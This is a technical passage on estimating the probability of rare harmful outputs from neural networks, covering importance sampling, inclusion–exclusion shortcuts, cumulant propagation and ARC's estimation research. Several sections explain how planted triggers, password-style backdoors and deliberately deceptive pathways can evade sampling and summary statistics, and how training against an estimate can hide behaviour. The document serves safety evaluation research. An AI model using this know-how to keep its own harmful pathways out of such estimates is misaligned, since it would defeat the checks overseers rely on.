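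The evidence covers only probabilities large enough to check by brute-force sampling. The comparison used 10,000 samples per query, too few to estimate probabilities far below 10⁻⁴ well, and left out queries for which sampling found no harmful response. For example, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but nobody has confirmed that figure. A harmless-looking rewording of the question raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, so even a correct estimate for one query can be a poor guide to similar ones.

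Importance sampling also requires the altered model to be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. Blending in the original model guarantees this, but some responses can still become extremely unlikely. If each token keeps at least half of its original probability, a 100-token response could still be up to 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the altered model. The estimate would be correct on average over unlimited samples, but in practice the method would never draw that response.

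Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by where the model's internal representations suggest each is heading. They copy responses in sparsely filled groups, drop some from crowded groups, and reweight the responses so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however they form the groups. If the representations are a poor guide, the estimate is noisier but not biased.

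However, being correct on average is not enough. Ordinary counting is correct on average, but it nearly always returns zero for a sufficiently rare event. Its average is right only because an occasional run returns far too high a number.

### A pathway that the samples miss

A fit to ordinary scores can miss a rare switch like the ReLU unit described earlier. An example with Wu and Hilton's budget shows how large the error can be. Suppose a network produces a harmful output whenever some score is above zero. On ordinary inputs, the score follows a bell curve with mean −6 and standard deviation 1, written N(−6, 1), so it is above zero with probability about 10⁻⁹.

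Now add a pathway that is active on one input in 10⁷ and raises the score by 10. When it is active, the score follows N(4, 1) and is almost always above zero. The tail probability becomes

10⁻⁷ × 0.99997 + 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The chance that 65,536 random inputs include at least one that activates the pathway is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^65,536, or about 0.7%. In the other 99.3% of cases, the researcher sees an ordinary bell curve, fits it well, and reports a probability of about 10⁻⁹, which is too low by a factor of about 100.

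Even in the lucky cases, the bell-curve estimate would rise by only a few percent, because one score near 4 among 65,536 scores near −6 barely changes their mean and standard deviation. Counting, by contrast, would give an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ from one success in 65,536 runs, which is 150 times too high.

More sophisticated fits do not solve this. QLD would recombine 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but if the pathway was inactive in all the originals, none of the combinations would contain its effect. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the tail probability at the ten highest scores, similar to the approach of Jones and colleagues, would typically give an estimate a little under 10⁻⁸. This fit also has no information about the pathway, and its estimate is closer to the truth only because a straight line overestimates the tail of a bell curve.

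No estimator that uses only these samples can be reliable here. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has the pathway. In 99.3% of cases, the samples would look the same for both networks, and so would the activations if the pathway changes nothing while inactive. An estimator would then have to give the same answer for both, although the true probabilities differ by a factor of 100. The best compromise, 10⁻⁸, is wrong by a factor of ten for each.

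The error can be much larger. If the pathway were active on one input in 100,000, the samples would still include no such input about half the time, and the fit would be too low by a factor of 10,000. Without assumptions about the tail, 65,536 samples with no harmful output show only that the probability of such an output is probably below about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Any smaller estimate assumes that the unsampled part of the distribution continues the pattern in the samples. Planted triggers, such as Gaperon's, are built to violate that assumption.

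### When a search finds the pathway

Importance sampling has an advantage here because it doesn't rely on random inputs happening to activate the pathway. The two networks in the example have different weights, so the gradients that guide the sampling can differ too. Whether the gradients help depends on how the pathway responds to inputs that only partly match its cue.

Suppose the cue is three particular tokens in fixed positions, each with a probability of one in 215, so that all three appear together on about one input in 10⁷. Suppose the pathway also responds slightly to each token alone, so that each raises the score by 1 on its own and all three together raise it by 10. The single-token effects are too small to change the tail probability much, but they show up in the gradient.

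At a temperature of 0.2, the lowest that Wu and Hilton tried, ITGIS would multiply the relative weight of each token by e⁵, or about 150. Each token would then appear in roughly 40% of samples, and all three together in about 7%, or several thousand of the 65,536. Reweighting these samples would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁷. The researcher would not need to know that the pathway existed. At a temperature of 1, the initial weights would increase only by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and the search might well miss the combination.

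If the pathway does not leak, the search has no gradient to follow, just as training gets none from an inactive ReLU unit. The smoother GELU units in Wu and Hilton's models are not much better. Well below the threshold, their slope is tiny and negative, so if the cue raises the unit's input, the gradient points weakly away from the cue. A password check that gives no credit for a partly correct password is harder still, because the search can only guess.

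A failed search may be hard to detect. In the example, importance sampling could easily find inputs on which the ordinary score rises above zero, because the gradient leads to them. It would measure their probability precisely and report 10⁻⁹. Repeated runs would mostly agree on this estimate, which is too low by a factor of 100.

Searching activations instead of inputs avoids some of this difficulty, because the search may find an activation that triggers the output even if no sampled input produced it. But the estimator still needs to know how often real inputs produce such activations. Parulekar and Liu get this frequency from a distribution fitted to ordinary samples, and they note that their estimate is only as good as that fit. If the pathway never appeared in the samples, the fitted distribution may give the wrong probability even for an activation the search has found.

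An event's probability can be easy to estimate even when no feasible search would find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit number, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without following the steps of the hash.

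Now suppose the model also has a branch that outputs that same hash whenever the input contains a password, which happens on one input in a billion. The probability is then about 10⁻⁹, but treating the output as random still gives 10⁻⁷⁷. Importance sampling would do no better unless it happened to sample inputs containing the password. An estimator would have to use something in the weights that reveals the branch to get the right answer in a practical number of runs.

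## How many pathways must an accurate estimate include?

Step 2 of the argument is that an accurate estimate of a tail probability must include every pathway that could contribute to it. Whether this is true depends on how the probability is spread across the pathways and what the estimate is for.

### The largest pathway and the sum

If only N pathways can lead to a rare output, and pathway i produces it on a random input with probability pᵢ, then the tail probability p lies between the largest pᵢ and the sum of all the pᵢ.

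The lower limit holds because the output appears whenever any one pathway produces it. For the upper limit, count how many pathways produce the output on each input. This count is at least 1 whenever the output appears, so its average over all inputs is at least p. The average is also the sum of the pᵢ, which gives

max pᵢ ≤ p ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, with n = N.

The upper limit is exact when no input triggers more than one pathway. The lower limit is exact when every input that triggers any pathway also triggers the largest one.

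If p is the sum of N pathways' probabilities, it is at least the largest of them and at most N times the largest. Someone who knows only the largest can therefore multiply it by √N to get an estimate that is wrong by at most a factor of √N in either direction, or about 32 for 1,000 pathways. This error is large, but much smaller than the 10,000-fold gap between one in a hundred million and one in a trillion.

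However, N has to count every way of producing the output, including combinations. If the output requires any three of 1,000 pathways to be active together, there are about 166 million possible triples. Matolcsi gives an example where N is far larger, too large for a factor of N to be useful. Someone prompts ChatGPT with ten random dictionary words and wants the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in "so many different unlikely ways" that Matolcsi does not see how anyone could estimate their total.

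### How the probability is spread

The table shows three ways of distributing the probability p over 1,000 pathways. The pathways are disjoint, so p is exactly the sum of their probabilities. The last three columns give the share of p that comes from the most probable pathways.

| Pathway probabilities | Tail probability | Largest one | Largest 10 | Largest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant: 10⁻⁸, the rest 10⁻¹² each | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ | 91% | 91% | 92% |
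| Equal: 10⁻¹¹ each | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Declining: pᵢ = 10⁻⁸/i² | 1.64 × 10⁻⁸ | 61% | 94% | 99.5% |

If one pathway dominates, an estimator can omit the other 999 and be only 9% too low. If all the pathways are equally likely, 100 of them account for a tenth of the total, and an estimate within 10% must include 900. If the probabilities decline, the ten most likely pathways account for 94% of the total and the top 57 for 99%. Step 2 is therefore nearly right for equal pathways but badly wrong in the other two cases.

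These shares apply only if the estimator includes the largest pathways. Ten pathways chosen at random from the declining list would contribute 1% of the total on average. An estimator can safely leave out pathways only if there is some reason to think they are small.

In engineering, rare failures often have one dominant cause. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) studies models of electrical grids in which power supply and demand vary randomly. The grid fails if the electrical phases at two connected points differ by more than a set limit. The model of the Polish grid had 5,772 such conditions. At the most permissive limit tested, the probability of any failure was about 3.7 × 10⁻²³, and a single condition had a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻²³. In a model of a large part of the European grid, the most likely of 7,936 conditions accounted for 62% of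 the total when the probability of failure was about 0.003, and 94% when it was about 10⁻²⁰.

Rarer failures are more concentrated because of the shape of the bell curve. If one failure requires a deviation of 5 standard deviations and another requires 5.5, the first is about 15 times as likely as the second. If both distances double, to 10 and 11, the first becomes about 40,000 times as likely as the second.

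*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under standard assumptions about how quickly the tails fall off, importance sampling aimed only at the most likely failures gets arbitrarily close to the true probability as the event becomes rarer. Textbooks had advised aiming at every failure region.

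Another test used a small neural network that recognized handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The goal was to estimate how often random noise added to a correctly classified image would change the network's answer. A week of computing found only the first 100 failure regions, and there may be many more. Yet the estimates were almost the same whether the sampling aimed at 1, 20 or 40 regions, and they agreed with brute-force counts where those were feasible. The largest region held between 78% and 81% of the total probability.

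Aiming at one region worked better than that share suggests because the method ran the whole network on every sample. Nearly 1% of the samples aimed at the largest region landed in other failure regions, and the method counted those failures too. In this case, the method produced an accurate estimate without needing a list of the failure regions.

These regions are sets of inputs, though, not parts of the network, and one pathway could be responsible for many of them. Also, the bell curve describes the noise that Bai and colleagues added, but the triggers in a language model don't have to follow it. If a thousand obscure names each set off the same harmful response, their probabilities would depend on how often people mention each name, and could easily be close to equal.

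Bai and colleagues also show what happens when an estimator misses a pathway as large as the one it found. They estimated how often a random walk would leave a band within ten steps, where symmetry made it equally likely to leave at the top or the bottom. In the version where leaving was rarest, sampling aimed only at the top gave an estimate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 0.6 × 10⁻⁸. The true probability was about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly twice the estimate. With 10,000 samples, there was less than a 1% chance that even one would leave at the bottom, so the results would almost certainly not have revealed the mistake.

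### What the estimate is for

How many pathways an estimator can leave out depends on what the estimate is for. For some purposes, being wrong by a factor of two might not matter.

One pathway can be enough to show that an output is too likely, since the output's total probability p is at least as large as the probability pᵢ of any single pathway. If a developer wants p below 10⁻⁹ and finds a pathway with a probability of 10⁻⁸, the model misses that target whatever the other pathways contribute. The developer still has to check that the pathway produces the output, because another part of the network might suppress it. If the developer can construct an input with the right cue, one run is enough to check.

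The Alignment Research Center points out that we can tell a deceptive model from a benign one without knowing how often a benign model would cause a catastrophe by accident. We only need to notice that the model might cause one deliberately under some conditions. The estimate can then leave out accidents, which are probably the hardest part because they could happen in countless unlikely ways, as in Matolcsi's ChatGPT example. Deliberate catastrophes may be easier to account for because the decision to cause one might depend on a single mechanism.

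But not finding such a pathway proves very little, because the estimator may have overlooked it. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound on p.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on an upper bound for p, that bound has to cover every pathway, because a pathway with no bound could have any probability. The bounds on individual pathways can be loose. In the example with one dominant pathway, suppose an analyst measures that pathway accurately and shows only that each of the others has a probability below 10⁻¹¹, ten times the true value. The bound on p is then 2 × 10⁻⁸, less than twice the true probability. For large grids, Owen and colleagues similarly suggest leaving the very rarest failures out of the sampling and adding their probabilities to the estimate, which makes it slightly too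 high.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, apply this approach to testing self-driving cars. They warn that general-purpose sampling methods can miss failure regions and greatly underestimate the probability of failure, without standard checks detecting the problem. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, along with some safe inputs, rather than trying to find the exact set of failures. The estimated probability of everything inside the boundary gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If the classifier is poor, the bound is too high but still correct.

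The guarantee depends on the assumption that increasing any input variable never turns a failure into a success. That may be reasonable for some physical risks, but it is false for a trigger phrase, since moving an input variable in either direction can change a word and switch the behavior off.

**Training** against the estimate falls between these two uses. Suppose developers can eliminate whichever pathways the estimator includes. In the declining example, eliminating the top ten reduces the true probability 17-fold. If the estimator finds the next ten each time it is rerun, and developers eliminate those too, the probability after ten rounds in total is about 180 times lower than at the start. This doesn't require a complete list of pathways, but the estimator must keep finding the largest ones that remain. If all pathways contribute equally, each round of ten removes only 1% of the original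 probability.

Training against the estimate may also make it less accurate. If the model can produce the same behavior through a pathway that the estimator overlooks, training may lower the estimate without lowering the real probability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Matolcsi thinks the estimate would have to be very reliable to avoid this. He still considers training against it promising, because it could work as a better form of adversarial training when triggers are too rare for testers to find, even if nobody can interpret the number as a real probability. He adds that a solution for the worst case would eventually need meaningful probabilities.

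### Skipping one gate

So far, leaving out pathways has been acceptable when there was some reason to think they were small. The best argument for step 2 is about a network where we have no such reason.

In a hypothetical network with N gates, each gate is either inert and never fires, or live and fires on one input in 10⁸, producing the harmful output. An estimator can inspect a gate to determine its type, and it can also run the network on random inputs. Suppose it inspects all but one gate and finds them all inert. The tail probability is then 0 if the last gate is inert and 10⁻⁸ if it is live.

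Running the network hardly helps, because a live gate has only about a 0.07% chance of firing in 65,536 runs. If it does not fire, the estimator must give the same answer for both networks, as in the earlier example of a hidden pathway. The best compromise in that example was wrong by a factor of ten, but here one of the true values is zero, so no answer is within a finite factor of both.

Inspecting a random sample of gates doesn't solve the problem either. If exactly one gate is live, and it is equally likely to be any of them, an estimator that inspects half the gates will miss it half the time. To find it 99% of the time, the estimator has to inspect 99% of the gates. It could skip most of them only if live gates were common, or if something else in the network indicated where they were.

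This proves the weak reading of the argument for such networks, which is that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of an estimator that skips a gate. The proof also applies to estimators that read the weights, whereas the earlier example applied only to those that relied on samples.

The proof only requires the estimator to inspect every gate, which takes time proportional to N. At a millisecond per gate, inspecting a million gates would take about 17 minutes. An ordinary run of a standard network already uses every weight at least once, so inspecting every gate is not an unusual amount of work for a computer. The estimator also doesn't have to explain how the network works. It could use a gate's weights and threshold to calculate whether any input can make the gate fire, without determining what the cue represents, such as a date or a password, or why training put the gate there.

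Real networks can be harder to inspect. Whether a unit in a late layer can ever fire depends on what all the earlier layers compute, and working that out may be computationally hard. Pathways may also share units or matter only in combination, so there are many more possibilities to inspect than units. The proof shows that having to include every pathway does not by itself make the task as hard as reverse engineering, but it does not show that inspecting a trained network takes little compute.

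### Combining pathways that are already known

An estimator that has the probability of every pathway must still combine those probabilities. Adding them counts an input several times if it triggers several pathways. The exact correction, called inclusion–exclusion, has a term for every combination of pathways. For 1,000 pathways, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 terms, too many for any computer to add up.

In 1983, the computer scientists Richard Karp and Michael Luby published a way around this. In their standard example, the input is a list of random bits, and each pathway is a conjunction, which means that it is active when certain bits all have particular values. A pathway that requires 27 particular bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, has a probability of 2⁻²⁷, or about 0.75 × 10⁻⁸. The algorithm works as follows:

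1. Calculate the probability of each listed pathway and add them up to get the total S.
2. Pick a pathway at random, with probability pᵢ/S.
3. Draw a random input on which that pathway is active, by setting the bits it requires and drawing the others as usual.
4. Count how many of the listed pathways are active on this input, and call the number L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average 1/L, and multiply the average by S.

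This works because an input that activates L pathways can come up in L ways, one for each pathway, so it appears L times too often. Counting each appearance as 1/L corrects for this, and the result is exactly p on average.

Suppose that one pathway requires bits 1 to 27 to be 1, and another requires bits 2 to 28 to be 1. Their probabilities add up to 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. Whichever pathway the algorithm picks, the other needs only one more bit to be 1, so it is also active half the time. 1/L is therefore ½ half the time and 1 the other half, so it averages ¾. Multiplying the sum by ¾ gives about 1.12 × 10⁻⁸, which is the correct probability that at least one pathway is active.

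Every sample triggers the event, so its rarity no longer matters. Owen and colleagues proved that with J listed events and n samples, the typical relative error is at most √((J + 1/J − 2)/(4n)), however small the probabilities are and however the events overlap. For 1,000 pathways, 25,000 samples bring this bound below 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about ten billion runs to reach the same accuracy for a probability of 10⁻⁸. On the Polish grid, Owen and colleagues used 10,000 samples to estimate a failure probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²³, with a standard error of 0.24% of the estimate.

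The amount of computation also grows slowly with the number of pathways. Karp, Luby and Neal Madras later published a faster version that tests one randomly chosen pathway at a time. According to *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (2020), it needs 8(1 + ε)m·log(2/δ)/ε² tests to get within a relative error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of pathways. For 1,000 pathways, a 10% error and 95% confidence, that is about 3.2 million quick tests.

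Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, have since made the method much faster. Their program combined 100 million conjunctions over 100 million variables in about six hours and 20 minutes, with a target error of 5% at 95% confidence. Computing the exact answer is infeasible even for much shorter lists. Exact counting is #P-complete, so an efficient method for it could also efficiently count the solutions to every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Allowing a small error avoids this difficulty, at least for lists of conjunctions.

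The same method works for other kinds of events. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) lists what the method needs for each set: its size, a way to draw random members, and a test of whether a given item belongs to it. To apply the method to a pathway in a neural network, we need to know how often the pathway produces the output, generate typical inputs on which it does, and recognize when it has done so, but we don't need to know what the pathway is for.

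All three are easy to get for a conjunction of input bits. They are much harder to get for a pathway whose cue is something like "the document was written after 2032", because the network computes this from thousands of words over many layers. The algorithm also cannot add a pathway that is missing from the list.

So most of the work is in obtaining the list rather than combining its entries. Owen and colleagues could write down all 5,772 failure conditions for the Polish grid from its wiring diagram, because each connection between two points contributes exactly two, one for each direction of the phase difference. Nobody has a comparable diagram of the pathways in a language model.

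## Can many pathways be counted together without identifying each one?

An estimator could include every pathway without listing them if it could compute their total probability directly. For some events this takes very little computation, even when the number of pathways is enormous.

### 102,091 combinations in one calculation

Suppose a network has 40 features, each on for half of all inputs and independent of the others, and it produces a harmful output whenever at least 36 of them are on. There are 102,091 combinations that meet this condition, and we can treat each as a separate pathway. Each has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, so the probability of a harmful output is 102,091/2⁴⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻⁸.

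A short recursion gives the same answer without listing any combination. Let q(j, m) be the probability that exactly m of the first j features are on. Then

q(j, m) = ½ q(j − 1, m) + ½ q(j − 1, m − 1),

starting from q(0, 0) = 1. The first term covers inputs on which feature j is off, and the second covers inputs on which it is on. After 40 rounds, adding up q(40, 36) to q(40, 40) gives the tail probability. The whole calculation fills in fewer than 900 numbers. With 1,000 features and a threshold of 600, there would be about 10²⁹¹ combinations, but the recursion would need only about half a million numbers.

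The recursion is short because the output depends only on how many features are on. If the features have different probabilities, the same method works with those probabilities in place of 1/2. The calculation gets harder if each feature adds a different amount to a score, because the number of possible totals can double with every feature. Rounding the totals keeps the table small but introduces some error near the threshold.

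Correlations are a more serious problem. Suppose the 40 features come in 20 pairs, and the two features in a pair are always on or off together. Each feature is still on half the time, but the harmful output now requires at least 18 of the 20 pairs to be on, which has a probability of 211/2²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. An estimator that ignored the pairing would underestimate this probability by a factor of about 2,000. The estimator therefore has to account for correlations, even though it doesn't need to identify each combination of features.

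### Multiplying instead of listing

The catastrophe detector described earlier fires when 20 independent directions are all large at once. Each is large with probability 1/100, so the detector fires with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. The same product can cover many pathways. Suppose each direction has its own ten features, any of which can make it large, and each feature is active on one input in a thousand. There are then 10²⁰ ways to choose one feature for each direction, but each direction is still large about 1% of the time. The estimator can therefore work out 20 probabilities from the 200 features and multiply them.

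This multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as independent until there is a reason to expect a correlation. The Alignment Research Center uses logical formulas called 3-CNFs to show how such an estimate can improve. A 3-CNF is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A random setting of the variables satisfies one clause with probability 7/8. If the clauses are independent, it satisfies all C of them with probability (7/8)^C.

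For 100 variables and 150 clauses, the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to more than 10²¹ satisfying settings. It doesn't require finding any of them and is exactly right on average over randomly chosen formulas.

A particular formula may have structure that makes the original estimate wrong. If no variable is ever negated, for example, having more true variables makes every clause more likely to be satisfied. ARC corrects for this by calculating the product separately for each possible number of true variables, then averaging the results, weighted by how often each number occurs. This correction, which uses one fact about the formula as a whole, gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for 100 variables and 150 clauses with no negations, about 8,000 times the original estimate.

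More elaborate versions alternate between a deduction step, which carries out one part of a computation exactly, and a projection step, which simplifies the result to stop it from growing too large, like rounding the totals in the recursion. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) applies this approach to several random problems, including 3-CNFs and the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active. On these two problems, the methods roughly match or beat random sampling for the same amount of computation. They still do worse than sampling on the permanent, a sum over all the ways of matching the rows of a table to its columns.

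ARC then tried to prove that such methods can always do strictly better than sampling. With N samples, the squared error of sampling shrinks like 1/N, so its total over all N is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator, one that doesn't assume untested inputs behave like tested ones, always has a finite total. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for random formulas and two other problems. It also reports a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, which shows that a finite total is not always possible. The counterexample leaves open the matching sampling principle, ARC's weaker conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling.

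### Carrying a distribution through a network

Few networks follow a rule as simple as "at least 36 of 40", but an estimator can work through the layers of a network much as the recursion works through the features. The estimator starts with a description of the input distribution, computes how the first layer changes it, and continues layer by layer to the output.

The simplest description is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, which needs only a mean for each neuron and a covariance for each pair. The estimator calculates the means and covariances after the next layer's weights and ReLUs, then replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian with the same means and covariances. At the last layer, it uses the Gaussian to calculate the probability of the event.

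Replacing a ReLU's output distribution with a Gaussian introduces errors. Suppose a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the ReLU, the output is exactly zero half the time, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would be negative 25% of the time, which is impossible for a ReLU's output. It would also exceed 4 with a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

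Much of this error disappears in a wide network because each neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of these outputs. The sum of many weakly related terms roughly follows a bell curve even if the individual terms do not.

The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants measure relationships that covariances don't capture, and they are all zero for a Gaussian. For example, let A and B be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and let C be A times B. Every pair is independent, so the covariances are zero. But the third-order cumulant of A, B and C is 1, because the product ABC is always 1. The probability that all three variables equal +1 is 1/4, while an estimator that used only the covariances would give 1/8.

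ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some maximum order K. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies it to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. It works as follows:

1. **Start with the inputs.** They are independent and follow the standard bell curve, so each variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
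2. **Apply the weights.** If each new value is a weighted sum of old ones, its cumulants are weighted sums of the old cumulants. For order 3, κ(Yᵢ, Yⱼ, Yₖ) is the sum of WᵢₐWⱼᵦWₖ꜀ κ(Xₐ, Xᵦ, X꜀) over all a, b and c. This step adds no error.
3. **Apply the activation function.** The estimator writes the ReLU as a series of polynomials suited to a bell curve. A formula then gives the new cumulants as an infinite sum of terms built from the old ones, and the estimator keeps only the first few terms.
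4. **Drop everything above order K**, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer. The first-order cumulants at the end are the estimated average outputs.

Step 3 works because the dropped terms are small. In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, and later terms in the series contain higher powers of it. At width 256, the covariance is about 1/16, so its square is about 1/256 and its cube is about 1/4,096.

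However, a neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting the series short there leaves an error that doesn't shrink either. The researchers therefore use a more exact calculation for terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

In a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, about 4.3 billion pathways lead from any one input to any one output. Every weight on these pathways affects the cumulants, but no cumulant describes a particular pathway, and the estimator never processes one individually. The computing resources it needs depend on the size of the cumulant tables rather than the number of pathways. A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has about 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion, although the researchers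 found a way to store the largest table in a fraction of the space.

### Results on random networks

The researchers tested the method on MLPs with random weights and layers of width n. To get within a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations because each layer has n² weights, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². The researchers proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε². The proof applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and requires a sufficiently small ε.

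In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. The researchers found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. But the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the algorithms often do worse than sampling in running time, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

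The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, which turns the average output into a probability. They tracked cumulants up to order 3 in networks with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695, the typical error was under 30% of the probability. With 5,695 samples, the typical error would be about 1,000%, compared with 100% for guessing zero. Cumulant propagation continued to beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

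These estimates are evidence against the strong reading of the argument, since they account for the whole network without modeling any mechanism individually. But rare events in these networks occur when many ordinary contributions happen to coincide, and random weights are very unlikely to contain anything like a password check. The experiment shows that an estimator can count a huge number of small contributions together, but it doesn't test whether the same summary would detect one large, rarely used pathway.

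### Deeper networks and a public contest

Even in random networks, the method gets worse with depth, because the estimate for each layer builds on the previous layer's approximation. The researchers conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. At width 256, going from 4 to 32 layers would multiply this bound by 8ᴷ, or 512 for K = 3. With eight hidden layers, their algorithms already began to do worse than sampling at K = 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can also make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

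The Alignment Research Center (ARC) built a public contest around this weakness with AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning competitions. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes the task, which is to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed compute budget. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms not to use sampling.

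Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, which closed in October 2026, the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. These networks have the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had done well.

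The successful sampling methods chose their inputs carefully. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used one fixed set of evenly spread inputs for every network and scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling, on a measure that takes into account both accuracy and the amount of computation. Another contestant, jamesrahenry, describes a team that replaced every approximation in the standard layer-by-layer formula with its true value, but the resulting method would still have placed only about fifth.

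The contest measured average outputs, where sampling works best, so it provides little evidence about probabilities that sampling can't estimate. The winning methods didn't need a list of pathways either. But one finding suggests that rare activity can matter even for an average. According to jamesrahenry, a team tried to save computation by leaving out neurons that rarely fire. Neurons that fired once in a thousand inputs had a disproportionate effect on later layers, and leaving out slightly too many doubled the error.

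### What a summary can miss

A summary of a distribution, such as its mean and variance, can be exactly right and still barely reflect a pathway that accounts for almost all of the tail probability. Suppose a network's output score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the network misbehaves whenever the score is above 0.8. This threshold is eight standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of misbehavior is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Now add a pathway that fires on one input in ten million and adds 1 to the score. The mean rises by 10⁻⁷ and the variance goes from 0.01 to 0.0100001, but the probability of misbehavior rises to about 10⁻⁷, more than 100 million times what it was.

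An estimator that fitted a Gaussian to the new mean and variance would still give about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. In the earlier sampling example, the hidden pathway was hard to detect because the samples probably didn't contain it. Here the estimator has the exact mean and variance, and both include the pathway, but the pathway has almost no effect on either.

The pathway would eventually show up in higher-order cumulants. It adds about 10⁻⁷ to the score's cumulant of every order. Measured in units of the ordinary standard deviation, this contribution is 10⁻⁴ at order 3, grows tenfold with each order, and reaches 1 at order 7. A layer-by-layer calculation would need a lot of computation to get that far, because a full seventh-order table for a layer of 256 neurons has about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries, more than ten trillion of them distinct.

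An exact mean and variance also guarantee little about how rare a high score is. They imply only that a score is at least eight standard deviations above its mean at most one time in 65, and some distributions reach that limit. An estimate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for that probability relies almost entirely on the assumption that the distribution is a bell curve.

One alternative is to describe the activations with features, as a sparse autoencoder does. In a 2024 post on tail risk, ARC proposes a version that doesn't learn from samples. This method models a layer's activations as a sum of features that vary independently, then uses that model to calculate the best features for the next layer. Because the calculation covers the whole distribution, it can in principle take into account events that samples would never contain.

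But "best" here means the lowest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones on average. For an event with true probability p and modeled probability r, it is

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

Because this is an average, it gives little weight to rare features, so the Alignment Research Center thinks a fit could leave out the "lethality" feature mentioned earlier.

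That weight can be very small. Suppose the lethality feature is active with probability 10⁻⁷, but the model gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a thousand times too low. Using natural logarithms, this error adds about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to the divergence. Now suppose an ordinary feature is active 50% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 49%. This error adds about 2 × 10⁻⁴, over 300 times as much. A fitting procedure with a limited number of features would therefore reduce the divergence more by correcting the ordinary feature by one percentage point than by correcting the lethality feature by a factor of a thousand.

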